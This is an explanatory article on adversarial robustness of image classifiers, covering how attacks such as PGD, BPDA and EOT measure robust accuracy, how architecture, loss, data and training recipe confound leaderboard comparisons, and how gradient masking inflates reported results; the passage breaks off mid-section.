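# Separating the effects of architecture and loss function on the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

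## Architecture, loss and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or truck. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows the network can make it give the wrong class by altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such alterations. Newer classifiers are often much more robust than older ones, and the papers that introduce them usually credit one novelty, such as a new architecture (the form of the network) or a new training loss (the quantity that training minimises). These claims are hard to check because a newer classifier tends to differ from an older one in several ways.

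A result from September 2026 shows the difficulty of separating the effects of architecture and loss. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) compared ResNet-50, a widely used network, with a classifier of their own design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. ResNet-50 correctly classified 82.17% of the test images when they were unaltered and 0.31% under attack. The new classifier correctly classified 86.81% and 76.63%, respectively. Both networks were trained only on unaltered images, which normally leaves a classifier with almost no robustness.

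The new network has a different encoder and a different loss. The encoder is the part that turns an image into a list of numbers (a feature vector), from which the final layer picks a class. The new one, AKOrN, comes from Miyato, Löwe and colleagues' *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024). Its units rotate and pull on one another's directions, so neighbouring units tend to line up. Before learning the ten classes, the new network trained for 400 epochs, or passes through the training set, on a predictive loss called X-PhiNet, which falls as the network gets better at predicting the features of one altered copy of an image from those of another. The figures for the two classifiers are consistent with the rise coming from the encoder, the loss, the combination of the two, or the extra training that came with X-PhiNet.

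### Adversarial examples and budgets

Suppose a classifier gives each class $k$ a score $g_k$, picks the class with the highest score, and correctly puts image $x$ in class $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for $x$ as an image $z$ with

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq y, \qquad \|z-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^n.$$

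The first condition means that the classifier misclassifies $z$. The second keeps $z$ within a distance ε of $x$, where ε is the perturbation budget. The third keeps each of the $n$ numbers in the image within the legal range.

The subscript $p$ indicates how distance is measured, and two measures are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

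A robust accuracy means little without the norm and budget of the attack, which determine how far an image's colour values can move. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes files that store each value as one byte, a whole number from 0 to 255. Attacks work on these values divided by 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets all 3,072 values move at once by up to 8 levels in either direction. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 instead limits the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can move every value by about 2.3 levels or a single value by 127.

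The usual budgets are those of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). They are 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. These limits are meant to ensure that no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and networks usually take in crops of 224 × 224 pixels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averages the results of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, which gives a sense of typical results.

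| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, in the third column, is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. In the strict definition that Croce and Andriushchenko's group use, an image counts only if the classifier is right for every perturbation within the budget. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. The attack may miss adversarial examples for some of these images,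 so the measured share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

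Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, starting from the original or from a random point near it, $y$ is the correct class, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. $L$ is a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains the rate at which the loss would change as each value in the image increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings back any value that has left the budget or the legal range. With a step of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a value that starts at 120 and keeps rising goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and the projection then keeps it at 128.

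Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. One of Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Two networks' robust accuracies are comparable only if the attack came about equally close to the worst case on both. Using identical attack code does not guarantee this, because some networks have gradients that keep an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist (gradient masking).

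Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make results more comparable. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new network. A second version, AutoAttack-rand, is for networks whose output varies randomly between passes, and it averages the gradient over several passes. Habibi and colleagues used it with 20 passes because their oscillators start from random states.

### Adversarial training

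Most robust classifiers owe their robustness to adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$D$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those within 8/255, and $\delta$ is one of them. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that makes the loss on an image as large as possible. The outer minimum is the problem of finding the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and the training program then updates the weights on the perturbed image as it would on any other. For CIFAR-10,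 Mądry's team used seven steps of size 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes standard training.

The formula also shows why the effects of architecture and loss are hard to separate. A new loss replaces $L$, as in TRADES, a popular alternative to plain cross-entropy on perturbed images. A new architecture changes the function that turns $x+\delta$ into class scores. PGD follows gradients through that function, so the perturbations change too, and two architectures with the same adversarial loss train on different images.

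### Encoder, head, loss and recipe

A trained classifier consists of an encoder and a head. The head, often a single layer, is the last part and turns the feature vector into one score per class. Training also requires a loss to minimise and a recipe, which covers all the other training choices: the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay, the augmentation (random crops, flips and stronger distortions of the training images), the number of epochs and the stopping rule.

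Three families of network are common in this field. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output, so a block computes $F(x)+x$ and only has to learn the correction $F$. In the ImageNet version, the encoder ends in an averaging step, and the head is one layer with 1,000 outputs. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) made such networks shallower and gave each layer more filters. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 convolutional layers and is ten times as wide as the original. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which doesn't use convolutions. It cuts the image into patches, treats them like the words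 of a sentence, and lets every patch exchange information with every other through self-attention.

The fourfold division is useful, but the boundaries between its categories are not always clear. For example, the activation function is a simple operation that a network applies to its numbers between layers. The common ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and GELU is a smoother curve of similar shape. An activation is part of the function that the network computes, so it belongs to the architecture. Yet *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) discusses the move from ReLU to GELU under the heading of training recipes. In the paper's experiments, this change alone raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 by about nine points. A reader who relied on that heading would attribute a sizeable effect of architecture to training.

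Some losses are used with extra layers during training, so switching to one also changes the network being trained. A contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. It normally acts on the output of a projection head, a small additional network that sits on top of the encoder only during training. X-PhiNet is not contrastive but also needs its own heads, which Habibi and colleagues replaced with a classification head after pretraining.

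Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, can be counted as part of either the loss or the recipe. Under plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding a term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Most papers list it among the settings, and counting it as recipe keeps the word "loss" for what researchers deliberately compare. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 7%. Their usual weight decay also gave much worse results when they replaced ReLU with ELU, SELU or tanh, so they cut it to a tenth. Anyone who swaps the activation must therefore either keep the recipe fixed, which puts the new network at a disadvantage, or adjust it, which changes two things at once.

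### Confounders and matched comparisons

A confounder is a difference between two classifiers that itself affects robust accuracy, so its effect gets mixed up with the effect under study. Pang's team listed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size from 32 to 256, and the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Any two of these methods may therefore differ in robust accuracy because of their settings rather than the ideas they propose. The problem extends beyond robustness research. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes papers that propose many changes together without ablation studies, which remove the changes one by one to find out which of them matter.

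A matched comparison separates these effects by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters (adjustable weights) to a ViT-Base with about 86 million, and had trained the two on different data, for different numbers of epochs and with different augmentation. Their own comparison used a transformer with about 22 million parameters, trained both networks for 100 epochs, and started from nearly equal clean accuracies. Comparisons within a single architecture family can be controlled even more tightly. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept the loss and training recipe constant and trained 125 versions of one WideResNet that differed only in the depths of their three stages.

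Even partly matching architectures can greatly change the estimate of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget were on average 12.01 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on record. The gap was 7.59 points when the comparison was with ordinary classifiers of the same or a closely related architecture, so more than a third of the apparent loss came from the choice of reference network. The smaller gap still doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary accuracies came from other people's training runs with different recipes, and many models had to be compared with a related architecture instead of their own.

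For the opening case, Habibi and colleagues ran both matched comparisons, putting X-PhiNet on the old ResNet-50 encoder and training the AKOrN encoder without X-PhiNet. Some mismatch remains because adding the loss also more than triples the computation. They estimate that training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for AKOrN alone and 4.0 × 10¹⁸ with the predictive stage added. The loss may also have a different effect on ResNet-50 than on AKOrN. Statisticians call this an interaction, and only a crossed experiment, which trains every combination of the chosen architectures and losses, can reveal it.

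## Comparisons of published models

The easiest way to compare architectures or losses is to attack trained classifiers from many research groups in the same way, as leaderboards and surveys do. If the attack is strong, these comparisons can show that one classifier is more robust than another, but seldom why. They are observational in the statistical sense, because each group chose its own architecture, loss, data and training recipe, and nobody changed one of these while holding the rest fixed.

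### How RobustBench works

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to track real progress in a field with more than 3,000 papers, where it was often unclear whether a defence worked or only made the usual attacks fail. They accept a classifier only if its gradients with respect to the image are generally non-zero, its output does not vary randomly, and it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. In their experience, defences that break these rules mostly make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rule against random output would exclude the AKOrN classifier of Habibi and colleagues.

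A submission also needs a public paper and the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises a loss based on the margin between class scores. The other two attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, the software warns that the result may be unreliable.

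Outside researchers can submit stronger attacks, and the ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. On the CIFAR-10 list, the model now in second place had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack lowered this to 73.10%.

RobustBench standardises the dataset, the perturbation budget and the attack, but not the training. Croce's group warns that other factors strongly influence the results and lists some in footnotes. For example, some entries have lower robust accuracy because they were designed to be compact or fast to train.

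### The leading CIFAR-10 entries

The next table shows seven entries from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench as of April 2026, when its newest models dated from 2024. The leaderboard doesn't list parameter counts or training compute, but the size of a WideResNet can be worked out from its name. A WRN-94-16, for example, has three stages of 15 blocks, each block has two 3 × 3 convolutions, and the layers in the three stages have 256, 512 and 1,024 filters. The parameter count is the number of weights, and the number of multiplications needed to classify one image follows from how often the network uses each weight.

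| Rank | Network | Parameters | Multiplications per image | Synthetic training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 53 billion | 300 million | 73.71% |
| 2 | Entry 1 with an operator added after training | 366 million | 53 billion | 300 million | 73.10% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 12 billion | 300 million | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | not listed | not listed | 50 million | 71.07% |
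| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 39 billion | 50 million | 70.69% |
| 9 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 5 billion | 20 million | 67.73% |
| 10 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 5 billion | 20 million | 67.31% |

The leading model on the leaderboard was trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's own training set. These images come from a generative model, which produces new pictures resembling those it learned from. The leaderboard still lists the leading model as using no extra data, because that column covers only real images from other collections, and the synthetic images are mentioned in a footnote. Models listed as using no extra data can therefore have training sets of very different sizes.

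Total training compute is unknown because the leaderboard lists only the architecture. It depends on the compute per pass, the number of images processed during training and the number of attack steps per image. A single pass through the top-ranked model takes about ten times as much compute as one through a WRN-28-10.

Among the top ten entries, larger networks also tend to use more data, so the table can't show how much each contributes to robustness. Some pairs of entries are more informative. Entries 1 and 3 come from the same paper and used the same number of synthetic images, but the larger network has 4.6 times as many parameters and is 2.12 points more robust. Entry 9 comes from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), which introduced a new loss, and entry 10 comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Both used the same architecture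 and number of synthetic images, and their robustness differs by 0.42 points. This gap may be partly due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.47 points with 10,000 test images. The training recipes may also differ in other ways.

### The leading ImageNet entries

On ImageNet, the leading networks are Swin, a transformer that applies self-attention within small windows of the image, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with several design features borrowed from transformers. The list of RobustBench models on PyPI, the Python package index, includes these entries for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

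| Rank | Network | Approximate parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | 200 million | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L | 200 million | 59.56% |
| 3 | Swin-L with an operator added after training | 200 million | 58.92% |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 400 million | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | 58.48% |
| 8 | Swin-B | 90 million | 56.16% |
| 11 | ConvNeXt-B | 90 million | 55.82% |
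| 23 | Swin-B | 90 million | 38.30% |

The list omits pretraining data, synthetic images and compute, which clearly matter. Two networks with the same architecture, Swin-B, differ by 17.86 points. Entries 8 and 11 come from one research group and differ by only 0.34 points, although one is a Swin-B and the other is a ConvNeXt-B of about the same size. Whatever causes the gap between the two Swin-B networks has a far larger effect than the choice between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B had for that group.

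The list also omits *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reports an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, much higher than any entry in the table. That result came from a network with one billion parameters and a training set of one billion images, so network size and the amount of data again increased together.

Surveys that test pretrained networks also have difficulty isolating the effect of architecture. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) simulated distribution shifts, noisy inputs and adversarial attacks on ConvNeXt, ViT, ResNet and Inception-V3 models. The models were trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and the much larger ImageNet-22K. A difference in robustness between two of them can therefore reflect the pretraining data as well as the architecture.

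### Settings behind published training methods

The leaderboard lists architecture and data but omits most of the training recipe. Pang and colleagues, however, surveyed 21 methods and showed how common each setting was.

| Setting | Values among the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 in nine, 0.0005 in eight, 0.0001 in four |
| Batch size | 128 in eleven, 256 in five, and 32, 50, 60 or 200 in the others |
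| Initial learning rate | 0.1 in fourteen, otherwise from 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Learning-rate schedule | sudden drops in eighteen, a smooth cosine curve in two, a single rise and fall in one |
| Epochs | 30 to 300, with 200 in eight |
| Early stopping | training in two, the training attack in two, neither in seventeen |

Papers that share an architecture also differ in their training settings. Pang's team compared TRADES with the plain adversarial training of Rice and colleagues (2020). The TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002 and started each attack from Gaussian noise, while Rice's group used 0.0005 and uniform noise. During the attack, the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, used long-run averages in TRADES and the current batch's statistics in the code from Rice's group. In Pang's experiments, switching between the two sets of settings could change robust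 accuracy by about 5 points with no change of loss. Crediting the difference between the two published methods to the loss could therefore be wrong by that much.

RobustBench lists both its TRADES model and the older model from Mądry's group as WRN-34-10, with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 53.08% and 44.04% respectively. According to Pang's survey, Mądry's group trained for 200 epochs without stopping early, while TRADES stopped after 76, one epoch after a cut in the learning rate. Early stopping alone can improve plain adversarial training considerably, so the difference in loss may explain only part of the gap of about nine points.

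### The main confounders

The newer model in a comparison usually benefits from greater capacity, which is roughly the size of the network. Larger networks tend to become more robust under adversarial training, so a new architecture looks better than it is when it has more parameters than the architectures it is compared with. A new loss function gets the same unfair advantage if it is tested on a larger network. A compact architecture is at a disadvantage, so its design may be better than its rank suggests.

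Something similar happened in metric learning, where researchers train encoders to give similar images similar feature vectors. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-examined several years of papers that claimed large gains from new losses. They found that some papers had compared a new loss on a strong encoder with older losses on weaker ones. When they retrained the methods with the same encoder and comparable settings, most of the claimed progress disappeared.

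Extra training data can affect robust accuracy more than network capacity does. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) has two WRN-70-16 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, one trained with extra real images, which reaches 65.87%, and one trained without them, which reaches 57.14%. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), a PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%, although it has only about 11 million parameters and the WRN-70-16 has 267 million. Someone who compared only this small network with the large one trained without extra data might wrongly conclude that small networks are more robust.

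Differences in training data can reverse the ranking of two architectures, as in this invented example. Suppose an old and a new architecture would have the robust accuracies below, but the only published models are the old one trained without synthetic images and the new one trained with them.

| | No synthetic images | 20 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 55% (published) | 63% (nobody trained it) |
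| New architecture | 53% (nobody trained it) | 61% (published) |

On a leaderboard, the new architecture wins by 6 points. Yet it is 2 points worse in both columns. If $R(a,d)$ is the robust accuracy of architecture $a$ with data $d$, the published gap splits into

$$R(\text{new},\text{more})-R(\text{old},\text{none}) = \underbrace{R(\text{new},\text{more})-R(\text{old},\text{more})}_{61-63\,=\,-2} + \underbrace{R(\text{old},\text{more})-R(\text{old},\text{none})}_{63-55\,=\,+8}.$$

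The first term is the effect of the architecture, and the second is the effect of the data. The leaderboard gives only their sum.

Averaging over many models does not remove the error. If there were ten models of each architecture with the same accuracies as in the table, and nine of the new ones but only one of the old ones used synthetic images, the averages would be 60.2% for the new architecture and 55.8% for the old. The new architecture would still lead by 4.4 points, even though it is worse. Comparing only models that used the same data would correct this, provided that each group included both architectures. The real CIFAR-10 leaderboard often does not meet this condition. For example, its only transformers are three XCiT networks that all used extra data, so no statistical adjustment of the leaderboard can estimate how a transformer would perform without extra data.

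Comparisons of published models favor methods that use more compute. A method that needs more epochs or more attack steps may gain robustness only because the network trains for longer, and the baseline might have improved too with the same resources. Fast methods look worse than they would if all methods used equal compute. RobustBench's footnotes identify several fast methods, including a PreActResNet-18 with 43.21% robust accuracy from *Fast is better than free* (2020). However, adversarial training that runs too long can lower robust accuracy on new images.

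The training recipe can bias a comparison in either direction. Researchers often tune their own method carefully and take the baseline's settings from an older paper, which favours the new method. But a recipe developed for ResNets can limit the performance of a very different architecture. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can matter as much as many proposed improvements. When Pang's team switched from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 48.51% to 44.04%. They also found that weight decay affected robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy, so two models with nearly equal clean accuracies may still have been trained with recipes of very different quality.

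A final source of bias is the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of a network's weights at some point in training. If robust accuracy peaks and then declines, a group that reports its best checkpoint has an advantage over one that reports its last. Using the test images to choose the best checkpoint also inflates the result, and the inflation tends to grow with the number of checkpoints tried. A separate validation set avoids this. The attack used to make the choice also matters. When Pang's team weakened the training attack by stopping it early, accuracy against ten-step PGD hardly changed, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about 2 points, so anyone choosing between those models with PGD alone would have missed the loss.

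### A checkpoint comparison with a limited claim

Comparisons of finished models can still be useful if researchers claim only what the comparisons support. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, October 2026) studied contrastive encoders such as CLIP, which is trained to give an image and its caption similar features. It compared ordinary CLIP with four versions further trained on adversarial images, and with SigLIP, a related encoder with a different loss. Yang and Zhou altered photographs so that each encoder would match them to the name of a wrong class, then tested whether the changes also increased an independent ResNet-50's evidence for that class. This test measures a different outcome from robust accuracy.

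Yang and Zhou measured the evidence for the target class as the rise in the ResNet-50's score for that class relative to other classes, minus the average rise for randomly chosen targets. Images altered to fool the four robust encoders contained more of this evidence than images altered to fool ordinary CLIP. The difference was 1.83 to 2.55 units at a budget of 16/255, and 2.60 to 4.45 units at 64/255. All eight comparisons passed their statistical tests. None of the encoders reached the reference level of 5.37 units, which they had set by blending photographs half and half with real pictures of the target class.

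Yang and Zhou describe their result as a checkpoint comparison, not a matched training intervention, so it does not establish that adversarial training caused the difference. Adversarial training is still the obvious explanation, and the agreement among four training methods makes it more plausible. They say that identifying the cause would require training a series of encoders that differ only in the strength of adversarial training, which they did not do. They also could not confirm which released version of one encoder, FARE, they had used, so they were unsure of its training budget. SigLIP behaved much like ordinary CLIP, but they did not use it to identify the cause because it differs from CLIP in loss, scale and recipe. Their narrower claim, that these robust checkpoints yield more independent evidence than these ordinary ones under the same attack, does not depend on any of this missing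 information.

### Hypotheses and counterexamples

Leaderboards are a good source of hypotheses. The small gap between the ninth and tenth CIFAR-10 entries suggests that the new loss adds little robustness when a WRN-28-10 is trained with 20 million synthetic images. The similar results of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B suggest that convolutional networks can be about as robust as transformers of the same size, contrary to some early claims that transformers are more robust. Retraining the networks with everything else held fixed would test both hypotheses.

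Published models can also refute claims that a component is necessary, even when the models are not matched. For example, the PreActResNet-18 with 58.50% robust accuracy is a counterexample to the claim that a CIFAR-10 classifier needs a large network to exceed 57%. The claim rules out every small network, so it does not matter that this one was also trained with 100 million synthetic images. ConvNeXt-L similarly refutes the claim that only a transformer can exceed 58% on ImageNet. Claims that a component is sufficient can be refuted in the same way. WRN-28-10 entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard range from 0.00% to 67.73%, so that architecture does not guarantee robustness.

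The AKOrN classifier had a measured robust accuracy of 76.63% without adversarial training. This would refute the view that high robust accuracy requires adversarial training, but only if the classifier is as robust as it appears. A stronger attack could still lower the figure.

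## Re-evaluations with stronger attacks

A re-evaluation takes a classifier that someone has already trained and attacks it again with a better method. The weights stay the same, so any fall in robust accuracy means that the earlier attack missed adversarial examples. For two classifiers A and B, the measured difference is

$$\hat R_A-\hat R_B=(R_A-R_B)+(m_A-m_B),$$

where $\hat R$ is measured robust accuracy, $R$ is true robust accuracy, and $m$ is the share of images on which the attack misses an adversarial example that exists. A new architecture or loss can raise $m$ without changing $R$.

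Re-evaluation with a stronger attack can reverse a ranking. Zhang and Xu (2020) reported 68.7% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network, 21.7 points above the 47.04% that Mądry's group had reported for theirs. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on both, the newer network's robust accuracy fell to 36.45% and the older one's to 44.04%.

### Vanishing gradients from large logits

PGD works only if the gradient shows which changes to the image would raise the loss. Gradient masking occurs when it doesn't, although adversarial examples exist. The simplest cause is the size of the logits, which are the class scores $z_i$ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

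$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every coefficient in the formula is close to 0.

Suppose an image belongs to the first of three classes and has logits 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying the logits of every image by 10 or 100 preserves their order, so every prediction and every adversarial example stays the same. The next table shows the values computed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

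| Logits | Probabilities | Coefficients in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 1, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 500, 300, 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. All the coefficients are then zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and PGD never leaves its starting point. In the middle row, the small probabilities are stored as nonzero numbers, but adding 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 gives exactly 1 after rounding. The first coefficient becomes zero, and the attack stops pushing down the score of the correct class.

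Croce and Hein found this problem in a real network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and a cross-entropy attack lowered this only to 79.67% because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement, and the full AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 40.22%.

Ordinary training can produce such logits. Once a network classifies an image correctly, larger logits reduce the cross-entropy further, from 0.14 in the first row of the table to zero in the last. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-20 trained on voting data. Both networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Networks trained with losses that lead to logits of different sizes can therefore differ in accuracy under a cross-entropy attack even if they are equally robust.

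### Other causes of gradient masking

Some layers have no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.69 becomes 1111110000. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the value to 0.72, which changes the code to 1111111000. But a very small change in the value does not alter the code, so the gradient is zero.

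Their remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards and replaces the troublesome layer with a similar smooth function only when computing the gradient. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, and BPDA lowered it to 30%. This is lower than the 47% they measured for Mądry's adversarial training without the encoding.

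Random forward passes cause a different problem. If a network drops some of its neurons at random, the gradient from one pass is partly noise, and a step that raises the loss in that pass may not raise it in the next. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over $n$ independent passes:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x),$$

where $r$ is the network's random state. Averaging 20 passes makes the noise about 4.5 times smaller. Athalye's team needed only 10 passes to bring one such network, which its designers had tested with a single gradient step, to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

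Long iterative computations can also mask gradients. The gradient through a loop is a product of one factor per step, so if every step halves it, 50 steps shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Factors above one make it explode instead. Memory is another obstacle, because exact differentiation normally requires storing every step.

DiffPure uses a generative model to clean an image in about 100 small steps before classifying it. The original evaluation approximated the gradient with an adjoint method, which *ADBM* (2024) reports was later found to be flawed. The attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) instead computes gradients through a version with steps five times as large, which is short enough to differentiate directly. AKOrN updates its oscillators repeatedly from random starting states, so both randomness and iteration could affect attacks on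 it.

Masking can also appear without these obvious causes. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in networks with a fully differentiable convolutional front end and a skip connection, so checking that every layer has a gradient does not rule out masking.

### Defences that failed under adapted attacks

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and weights, but none had a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their robustness below the claimed level.

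Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Two of the thirteen are especially relevant here because one changes the architecture and the other changes the loss.

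The architectural defence replaces ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation function that keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr's team attacked a version that keeps the top 10%. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Even with 400 steps, PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

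Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this had the following effect on two ResNet-18 networks:

| k-WTA network | Robust accuracy reported | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

k-WTA removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, even though its reported 50.0% was slightly higher than the 48.51% that Pang's team measured for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18. A likely reason is that the training attack followed the same misleading gradients, so the network learned from weak perturbations. An architecture that masks gradients can thus both inflate the measured robustness and reduce the real robustness.

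The other defence is the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. It gives each class $i$ a fixed centre $\mu_i$ and trains the encoder $g$ to place images near the centre of their class:

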